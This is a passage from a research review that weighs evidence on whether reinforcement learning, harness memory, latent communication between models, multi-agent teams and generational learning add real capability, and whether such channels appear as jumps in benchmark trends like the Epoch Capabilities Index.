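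To test this, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on problems where all eight of its solutions had failed. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Since it had no successes to copy, it must have learned by making its failed attempts less likely. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base model can't, if developers order the training problems well.

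A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance per attempt were one in a thousand, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A small rise in that chance could look like a new ability. The rise above the base model's total on difficult tests is better evidence of a new ability, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the base model happened to miss.

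Two smaller reports also disagree about what happens when a model gets many attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) follows a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a practitioner's test of a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Comparison | First attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Start and end of training | 26.1% to 42.5% | Fell (256 attempts) |
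| Chen and colleagues | Fifth and twentieth pass over the training data | 37.3% to 37.7% | 75.2% to 70.6% (256 attempts) |
| Bangera and Gupta | Across 13 stages of training | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Before and after training | Rose by 2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3% (64 attempts) |

Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model could already solve the problems. The high starting figure of 94.5% supports this for most of the problems, but the rise to 96.9% does not, because a model that only became more consistent would not necessarily solve more problems in total. Their better evidence comes from simple classifiers that read the model's internal states. These detected reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage, so training had not given the model a clearer internal signal of its mistakes.

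*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, as well as the overall score. This would separate real discoveries from rare solutions that training happened to preserve. The distinction matters in practice because a user who can't check the answers gains little from 256 attempts. For that user, raising the first-attempt score from 1% to 25% makes a useless tool partly useful, even if the model learned nothing new.

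In all these experiments, the base model also writes out its reasoning. A tie at 256 attempts therefore suggests that the model could already use this channel sometimes, and that training made it do so reliably. It doesn't show that writing is worthless. In terms of Kulveit's telephone example, the model already had the wire and a poor modem before training.

Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems with known answers. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT‑5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. To find out whether reinforcement learning made this possible, researchers would have to give the same problems many times to the version of the model from before that training. Results from small models on school and competition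 mathematics can't settle the question for the most capable systems.

### Better memory with the same parameters

Developers can also add or repair a channel without training the model, by changing its harness. The harness is the software around the model that controls what information the model receives, what it can do and what it can store. Changing it can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

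In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public games had risen from 13.3% to 38.3% with unchanged parameters. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

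OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue. The model then used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores. It also changed both settings at once, so its headline comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, made its own comparison of two harnesses using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, and the best score with it on the semi-private games was 62.7% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, and the best score with it was 99.9%. The two scores were achieved at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls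 how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the better memory added 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,100 to $17,300. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Better memory also helped more than extra reasoning. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

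The score rose by more than 60 points even at the no-effort setting. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from how the harness stored the rest of the game. Researchers could test this by switching the two features on separately. They could also test how much the content of the memory matters with a mismatched-message control, in which the model receives a saved state from a different game.

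This result could support both Pope's and Kulveit's views. With the old harness, the model lost what it had worked out on one turn by the next, much as Pope says animals waste experience. Once the harness kept that work, the model could build up understanding over a game. But the model got no extra training data, and OpenAI says it trains and runs its models with their reasoning retained. The adapter therefore restored a channel the model had already learned to use, which fits Kulveit's point that a channel's value depends on what the receiver can do with it.

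A better model can also make up for poor memory. With the Standard harness, GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports compared the 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with a different harness, so they credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. OpenAI has not said how much of the difference between the two models came from data, compute or new methods, so the comparison does not show what kind of improvement made up for the poor memory.

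ARC Prize decided to report results for both harnesses from then on. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

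ARC Prize also observed that performance on a game was close to all or nothing. Once a leading model worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A modest improvement in memory could therefore raise the score a lot if it helped the model keep its observations until it understood the game.

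### Notes and programs that a model makes for itself

With the Standard harness, Astra had to decide what to write down, and it developed a compact notation. A single line might record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Other notes listed the exact order in which to extend or shorten parts of a mechanism. ARC Prize had seen other models develop such notation, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The harness hadn't changed, so Astra was getting more use out of the same channel by inventing a better notation.

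A tool that runs programs helps more than written reasoning does, because a computer carries out the long series of steps instead of the model. To track 1,000 shuffles in writing, a model has to produce about 1,000 correct notes. With a code tool, it can write a few lines that repeat one operation 1,000 times, so it has to state the rule correctly only once. A program for a million shuffles would be just as short, and a computer would run it with almost no chance of error.

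Astra used this ability when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. For longer games it built small libraries of programs. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its human tests had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

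The programs also store what Astra learned about a game as code it can rerun. If the model has only a note about a patrol's route, it must still work out where the guard will be next. In Kulveit's terms, the program is software and the note is closer to data, but the same model wrote both from the same observations.

### Does it matter whether the steps are in words?

The theorems require only that the result of one pass goes into the next, whether or not that result is in words. Researchers have built models that do this without writing. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") feeds the network's last internal vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. A looped transformer runs the same layers over its internal states several times before answering. Both methods add steps in sequence, which removes the limit that a fixed number of layers imposes, provided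 the number of repetitions can grow with the problem.

A vector would have no advantage over words for five cups, because an arrangement of them carries about 6.9 bits and a single GPT-2 token can carry up to 15.6. An arrangement of 100 cups carries about 525 bits, so a model would need at least 34 such tokens to write it down, whereas one large vector could in principle hold all of it. Vectors could therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for each step, but a model that writes out enough tokens could also solve any problem it can solve by passing itself vectors of limited precision.

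Words have practical advantages over internal vectors, however. They are less prone to the build-up of small errors, which also affects Drexler's vector messages. Models can also learn written reasoning from a huge number of published explanations, proofs and worked examples, but nobody has published a comparable collection of reasoning in internal vectors. Even if rereading changes the kind of computation a transformer can do, how well a model learns to use rereading may still depend on how much data is available.

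## What AI systems gain from communicating with one another

When one language model writes to another, the size of the vocabulary limits how much information each token can carry. With 131,072 possible tokens, the limit is 17 bits. The internal states behind a token consist of thousands of numbers, and *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 40,000 bits for one such state. Models also store a record of every token they have read. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts this record at 144 KiB per token for Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. That is about 1.2 million bits, nearly 70,000 times the 17-bit limit.

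Much of this capacity carries no new information. A model computes its internal states from the text it has read, so a copy with the same text can compute the same states. A copy without the text could learn at least as much by reading it as by receiving the states. The sender's states can also reflect knowledge that a different model lacks, so that model might gain more from them, but only if it can interpret them.

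Attempts to shrink the messages suggest how much of the capacity is spare. Rossi and colleagues replaced the full record of each token with a single vector about 18 times smaller. Sending ordinary source tokens as their numbers in the vocabulary, which the receiver can look up, made the messages another 75 times smaller. Du and colleagues cut a message to 8 internal states, under 2% of its original length, and kept about half of its benefit.

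### The forecast in AI 2027

The bandwidth argument is important in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario forecasts that by March 2027 a leading AI company will have models that think, remember and communicate in internal states instead of text, a medium it calls neuralese. In the scenario, neuralese is one of the breakthroughs that speed up AI research.

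At the time of publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had used the idea in its frontier models. They suspected that it made training inefficient. A developer can train a model on all the tokens of a written text in parallel, but a model that feeds its own states back into itself has to compute them one after another. They expected better techniques to make the trade-off more favorable by 2027.

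According to Rossi and colleagues, text was still the dominant medium between agents in 2026. Latent communication requires access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. Published experiments therefore use open models, most of them small, and can't show what companies do internally.

### How one model reads another's states

Most methods use the key-value cache. As a transformer reads, each layer computes a key and a value for every token and stores both vectors. To process a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and takes more from the values whose keys match best:

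output = Σ w_j · v_j, where w_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ exp(q·k_i/√d)

Here q is the query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. The formula works just as well if some keys and values come from another model, provided the receiver's queries can match them.

The best-known system for different models is Cache-to-Cache, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, describe how it works:

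1. Both models read the same prompt, and each builds its own cache.
2. At each layer, one small network combines the two models' keys for each token and another combines their values. Each network calculates a correction to the receiver's version.
3. Learned weights scale the corrections, and a learned switch decides which layers accept them.
4. The receiver answers from its corrected cache.

Training changes only the networks between the models, which together form the interface. Between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, the interface has 478 million parameters, over 40% as many as the two models combined. An interface that large has ample capacity to learn things other than translation.

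In Interlat, a system built by Du and colleagues, the sender writes a plan, and the receiver gets the sender's final-layer vector for each token in place of the words. A small adapter translates the vectors. Early in training, ordinary words replace a random share of the vectors so that the receiver learns the new medium gradually. On simulated household tasks, the receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% without the gradual introduction and 4.1% without the adapter.

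More capacity doesn't always help, either. Latent Cache Flow compresses the two caches into a short vector before calculating the corrections. A vector of 256 numbers gave better results than one of 512, and both did better than Cache-to-Cache despite using a much smaller interface.

### Messages made for the wrong question

A receiver may do better with an interface without using the messages sent through it. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each receiver a message the sender had made for a different question from the same test. Unlike a content-free control, this message contains the usual kind of information, but about the wrong question.

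They compared two quantities for Cache-to-Cache and for LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass their whole caches along a chain without a trained interface. The system gain is the receiver's accuracy with the right message minus its accuracy when working alone. The pairing gain is its accuracy with the right message minus its accuracy with a wrong one. The tests included MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games.

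| System | Test | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache | ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

A fifth comparison tested LatentMAS on arithmetic problems, and the pairing gain was again no more than 0.60 points. Nearly all of Cache-to-Cache's gain therefore came from its trained interface, which in effect upgraded the receiver. LatentMAS has no trained interface, so most of its gain must have come from something else, probably the extra computation along the chain.

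Wu and colleagues replaced a sender of 0.6 billion parameters with larger ones, up to 8 billion, and trained an interface for each. The sender's own score on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the combined system's score rose by only 3.54. A small gain like this is what we would expect if the messages hardly matter.

These results don't rule out that Cache-to-Cache sometimes transmits something useful. The figures in the table come from single runs. When Wu and colleagues trained their own interfaces, 13 of 20 pairing gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the largest was 2.80 points. The receiver could also read every question itself, so it had little need for a message.

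Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, show that a model needs much less of another model's cache when it can also read the problem. They had a 4-billion-parameter model send its cache to a copy of itself and blanked out all but 10 of the cache's 288 parts. When the copy could also read the problem, it still solved 88.3% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 91.7% with the whole cache. When it couldn't read the problem, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

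### A method in which the content matters

Wu and colleagues then built Draft-KV, in which the sender first writes a draft answer and the interface passes on the cache entries for the draft instead of the question. The interface has about 1 million parameters, and the receiver reads the entries through a separate attention branch in four of its layers.

Training has three stages. The receiver first learns to reproduce the sender's text from the cache entries alone, and then to answer general requests with the help of a draft. Finally, it learns to answer science questions, using the loss

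N_right + 0.1 · max(0, N_wrong − N_none − 0.1)

Each N is the receiver's loss on the correct answer when it gets the right message, a wrong message or no message. The second term applies only if a wrong message is clearly worse than no message. Without such a term, training could produce a large pairing gain just by making wrong messages more damaging.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 37.45% on MMLU-Redux on its own, 78.04% with the right messages from a model with 8 billion parameters, and 36.40% with wrong ones. The content of the messages therefore accounted for essentially the whole gain. The system gain and the pairing gain were both positive in all 35 combinations of models and tests in which both models saw the question.

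The draft was the useful content. In a version with a smaller sender, Wu and colleagues retrained the interface to pass on the entries for the question instead of those for the draft, and the pairing gain on MMLU-Redux fell from 28.23 points to 0.09.

The 8-billion-parameter sender scored 75.04% by itself, so the small receiver's rise from 37% to 78% came mostly from access to a better model's answers. Pope could call this a data-like gain, because the receiver benefits from everything the sender learned in training. The gain also depends on the sender's computation. The system took 12.0 seconds per question, and the sender spent 11.9 of those writing the draft. The receiver alone took less than 0.02 seconds.

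The content of messages also mattered in Interlat. With messages from a different task, its success rate fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, close to the 62.1% it achieved with no message. Du and colleagues had trained the receiver to respond differently to right and wrong messages, so some of this sensitivity came from training. A single agent trained on written plans still succeeded 67.1% of the time, and on unfamiliar tasks Interlat led that agent by only half a point.

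The receiver learned to use Interlat's messages suddenly. For about the first 2,000 training steps, it didn't distinguish right messages from wrong ones. Soon after step 2,200, the loss that measures this distinction dropped sharply. A training loss has no pass mark, so the scoring method didn't make gradual learning look sudden. Like Kulveit's telephone wire, the channel was available well before the receiver could use it. But the overall benefit was only 8 points, so a sudden change in how a system uses a channel doesn't guarantee a large gain in ability.

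Training the sender to produce compressed messages of 8 states raised the success rate from 64.0% to 66.4%. This gives some support to Drexler's argument that vectors let training improve the sender as well as the receiver.

### When a pair beats both of its members

According to the published scores, Draft-KV outperformed both the sender and the receiver in 33 of the 35 combinations. With the 8-billion-parameter sender and the small receiver, its lead over the sender ranged from 0.2 to 5 points. Draft-KV can outperform both models when they make different mistakes and the receiver tends to rely on the sender when the sender is right.

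Wu and colleagues examined this on ARC-Challenge with a sender of 1.7 billion parameters, which got 241 questions wrong and 931 right. When the receiver was given the sender's internal states, it corrected 58 of the wrong answers and changed 10 of the right answers to wrong ones. When it was given the same drafts as text, it changed about 69 right answers to wrong ones. The internal states therefore helped mainly because the receiver abandoned fewer correct answers.

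Part of the receiver's lead over the sender may come from the scoring. Wu and colleagues extracted the sender's answer from a draft of at most 512 tokens, which could end before the sender reached an answer. They scored the receiver by the option it gave the highest probability, so it always had an answer.

A pair of models can also outscore both of its members without communicating. On ARC-Challenge, the two models in one Cache-to-Cache pair scored 39.76% and 39.08% alone. Together they scored 54.52% with the right messages and 54.10% with mismatched ones. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu tested Latent Cache Flow on the same two models, and it scored 57.65%. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have scored 54.43%. Because the test had no mismatched-message control, the gain may reflect cooperation, but it could again have come from the interface.

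*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) rules out that explanation because its method, CacheFuse, uses no trained interface. CacheFuse computes a weighted average of two models' caches, which must have the same shape. With equal weights, a 4-billion-parameter model using its own cache averaged with that of an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than either model alone on all four tests, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The largest lead was 8 questions out of 500. With a pair of smaller models, no mixture matched the stronger model's score, and replacing the receiving model's cache entirely with the other's reduced it to guessing.

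In the opposite direction, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 to 2.8 points from a text hint written by the smaller model, more than from any mixture of caches. But without the hint it would have answered immediately, so it may have benefited from having some reasoning to read, whichever model wrote it.

The benefit of cooperation is clearer when each model holds information that the other needs. Wu and colleagues split the evidence for each question at random between sender and receiver. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, the 8-billion-parameter sender scored 35.21% alone and the small receiver 32.28%, but together they scored 42.48%. Pairs beat both members in 7 of 14 such comparisons, all with senders of at least 1.7 billion parameters. A wrong message now lowered the score to an average of 11 points below the receiver's score alone.

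This resembles Kulveit's hunters, who gain by telling one another where the deer is. But someone could also give all the evidence to one model. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu compared these approaches using two copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with each copy reading five of ten paragraphs.

| Arrangement | Exact answers | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, five paragraphs | 14.48% | 104 ms |
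| One copy, all ten paragraphs | 16.77% | 117 ms |
| Two copies, written messages | 20.53% | 502 ms |
| Two copies, internal states | 25.28% | 94 ms |

Both pairs beat the single copy that had read everything, so pooling information can't fully explain their gains. The pair that used text needed no extra training, but its sender wrote up to 200 tokens before the receiver answered, and a single copy might have gained as much by summarising the paragraphs first. The pair that used internal states needed little time, but its interface had been trained on HotpotQA questions and the single copy had not. Chen and colleagues also report that a receiver did better with the translated caches of two other agents than when it read all the documents itself, again after training for that task.

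### Teams that divide the work

If pooled information and extra computation explain most of the gain, teams should help most when a task splits into parts and least when every agent sees the same problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and its partners, tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. It standardised the tools and token budgets so that teams couldn't do better simply by writing more.

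On financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's finances at the same time, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which agents craft objects step by step, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each step changes which materials are left for the next, so the work is hard to divide, and coordination uses tokens that a single agent could spend on planning. Teams also brought little or no benefit once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task.

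A later comparison fits this pattern. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026) gave the same questions to a single model and to two teams of four copies of it. The copies in each team planned, criticised, refined and answered in turn. One team exchanged text, and the other exchanged internal states.

| Test | 4B alone | 4B text team | 4B latent team | 9B alone | 9B text team | 9B latent team |
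|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard science | 94% | 92% | 91% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Arithmetic problems | 92% | 85% | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Medical exam | 80% | 81% | 77% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Basic programming | 73% | 75% | 73% | 85% | 79% | 76% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 70% | 77% | 87% | 83% | 93% | 90% |

Averaged over the six tests, the smaller model scored 84.8% alone, 85.0% in the text team and 86.7% in the latent team. The larger model scored 91.2% alone and 90.5% in either team. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The text teams generated two to five times as many tokens as the single model, with no clear overall benefit. The latent teams were faster than the text teams, but most were slower than a single model.

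HumanEval+ is the exception, since both kinds of team did better on it at both sizes. Programs often contain mistakes that a second look can catch, and a single model might do as well if it reviewed its own work.

Teams are more useful when the material is too long for one model. Rossi and colleagues divided about 120,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles among three agents, which sent messages to a fourth. The fourth agent had to answer questions such as what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest US states. The researchers' method, CacheBack, uses the fourth agent's question to select what the others send. Each agent appends the question to the text it has read, measures how much attention each earlier token receives from the question, and sends the tokens that receive the most.

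On 50 such tasks, CacheBack was 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points more accurate than teams of the same models that wrote reports. With Qwen 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 55.3% and cut the median time from 612 seconds to 192.

The scoring probably magnified the difference, because an answer counted only if every part was correct. The messages contained 95.8% of the needed information with CacheBack and 89.5% with written reports. If an answer requires five facts and each is included independently at those rates, the receiver gets all five 81% of the time with CacheBack and 57% of the time with written reports.

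Most of the vectors CacheBack sends stand for tokens in the original articles, so it works much like quoting the relevant passages. Agents that wrote reports had to paraphrase, and a text team that quoted the same passages might close much of the gap with CacheBack. As with the drafts in Draft-KV, what agents send may matter more than whether they send it as words or vectors.

### Passing skills to the next generation

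None of these teams accumulates knowledge over time, which both Pope and Kulveit say made human communication so powerful. Cook, Lu and colleagues tried to produce this accumulation in agents that learn by reward (*Artificial Generational Intelligence*, 2024). In one of their simple worlds, an agent must visit a series of goals in an order it has to discover. Each new agent could watch a member of the previous generation while exploring for itself.

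The experiments covered two kinds of inheritance. In the first, the agents' parameters stayed fixed, and each generation built up knowledge in its working memory during an episode. In the second, each generation trained new parameters, so the agents accumulated skills as well as facts. In both cases, later generations improved on earlier ones when training balanced watching other agents with independent exploration.

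An agent needs to copy its teacher to avoid starting from nothing, but it must also explore to do better than its teacher. Cook and colleagues designed the training to encourage both, so their results don't show that accumulation would begin by itself.

The agents that accumulated knowledge outperformed agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime, so extra experience can't explain the difference. Selection may explain it, since a newcomer that watches a successful agent sees mostly useful actions instead of the earlier failures. That would fit Pope's account. A fresh start may also help when each generation trains new parameters, because networks can get stuck after long training, as the smallest pre-trained models did when they had to learn Python.

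Vallinder and Hughes extended the idea to language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a game in which they could give some of their own resources to one another. The most successful agents survived each round of selection, and new agents received the survivors' strategies as written advice. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Both used the same channel, so the difference came from what each model wrote and how it used what it read. But the experiment measured cooperation, not capability, and the agents may have brought out behaviour that the model had already learned from human text.

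The experiment by Cook and colleagues comes closest to showing a gain beyond those from pooled information and added compute, because it held total experience equal. Even so, better-selected experience and fresh starts could explain the result, without any new way of computing. Among language models, each clear gain came with something the single model lacked, such as another model's knowledge, more computation or extra training. A stronger test would give one model all the information available to a group, the same total compute and equivalent training, then check whether the group still does better and whether its advantage disappears when its messages are mismatched.

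## Whether new channels appear as breaks in the record of AI progress

Most experiments on single channels use small models. Leading AI systems are much larger, and if a new channel makes their capability jump, their test scores should show a break around the time developers began to use it. But we can only identify a break by comparing scores with the earlier trend, and there are several ways to draw that trend.

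### Sizing a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised in 2020, the size of a jump is the number of years by which an advance arrived early:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a machine's output had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units, and five years later a new design reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years.

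Whether a new channel appears as a break depends on the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives rules for estimating that rate. The researchers normally assume linear or exponential growth, and take the average rate between two points instead of fitting a line through all of them. If progress speeds up, they usually wait until the third fast point before treating it as a new trend. They call a jump substantial if it equals 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, large if it equals 100 years, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

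Researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs, and found 88 substantial jumps. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. About a third of the trends had at least one of these 14. Large jumps are probably rarer in technology generally than in this sample, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

Neither of the AI trends they checked had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

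### The telegraph and the printing press

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused one of the largest jumps in the collection. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts it 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. The cable failed after six weeks. A better one followed in 1866 and was another 1,335 years ahead.

The first cable took about 16.5 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, or about six words an hour. At that rate, a 140-character message (some 25 words) would have taken about four hours, making the cable nearly 60 times as fast as a ship that took ten days.

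The number of years is much less certain. Ships would have taken about 400 years to become 57 times as fast if they had been getting 1% faster every year, and about 5,600 years if they had gained a fixed 1% of their 1858 speed each year. AI Impacts' figure lies between the two, and the group says it did not vet the data thoroughly.

The cable greatly cut the wait for short messages but added very little to the amount of information that could cross the ocean. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner than the cable. A ship could also carry thousands of letters at once.

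Broader measures of communication show smoother progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies a system's data rate by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. This result also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential curve, but not ahead of the faster-growing curve that fits the data better. The page has a warning about uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion. The data also start too close to the first telegraphs to show whether those caused a jump.

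The printing press gave each generation a much better way to pass on knowledge, but it mainly made book production grow faster rather than jump. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the press arrived it was doubling every 43 years. The data points are 50 or 100 years apart, however, so a sudden rise within a few decades might not show up.

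### How far ahead of trend were the first reasoning models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows the same calculation for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a single score that combines nearly 40 tests. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of its reasoning model o1. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, o1-mini set a new record of 136.64. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, and GPT-4 had scored 126.19 in March 2023. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The jump is then

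(136.64 − 130.00) / 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 2.0 years.

Other reasonable baselines make it much smaller:

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Record models without reasoning training, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI's trend from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.4 |

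For o1-preview, which scored 135.77, the lead is 1.7 years on the slowest baseline and about half a year at 8.3 points a year.

The slowest baseline starts with GPT-4, which no model beat for almost a year, so it leaves out the steep climb before GPT-4 and includes the lull afterwards. The rate of 8.3, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, includes that climb. The rate of 6.4 relies on hindsight because it uses models released after o1-mini. The fastest baseline covers only four months, but models set four records in that time, and AI Impacts' rules would allow a researcher to treat those records as a new trend.

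The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02. With the first and third baselines, its lead could be anywhere from about six weeks to 2.4 years. If GPT-4's score is at the top of its interval, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lead can't be calculated.

*General capability*, an essay on forecaster Nuño Sempere's forum, also objects that the distance between two scores on the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ. A 15-point gain may therefore not mean the same thing at different levels, and converting points to years doesn't solve this. If the scale stretches differences above 130, o1-mini's lead will look too large.

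On every baseline in the table, o1-mini falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But that standard may be too strict for a fast-moving field. At 3.0 points a year, a model would have needed about 161 points in September 2024 to qualify. GPT-5.5 Pro passed that level in April 2026, so developers made as much progress in 22 months as the old rate would have produced in ten years, without any single jump of that size.

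Even so, o1-mini's gain of 6.6 points is the largest step in the record since GPT-4. The full version of o1 added another 6.0 points in December 2024, and no later record-setting model has added more than 3.2.

### Images and sound moved the index less

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model built to handle text, images and sound. It raised the record by 1.2 points, from 127.61 to 128.80. Against a trend of 8.3 points a year, that put it about two and a half weeks ahead, compared with 0.6 years for o1-mini.

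This comparison is a poor test of what images and sound contribute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that the index concentrates on programming and mathematics, where writing out intermediate steps helps a lot. A model could become far better at spoken conversation with hardly any change in its score. Earlier GPT-4 models could also read images, so vision was not new in GPT-4o. Still, the small rise is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that pictures barely improve how well a model predicts plain text.

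### Did progress speed up before o1?

Epoch AI's first analysis appears to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the records from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The earlier analysis required its two trend lines to meet, so it could find a bend but not a jump. That requirement can make an acceleration look earlier than it was. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. If progress had followed the lower line until o1-mini and then jumped to the upper one, forcing the lines to meet would tend to place the bend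 months too early.

Progress may also have sped up before September. The record rose quickly between February and June 2024, but partly because other developers were catching up with GPT-4 after a long lull. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is too wide to identify a cause. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break suggests.

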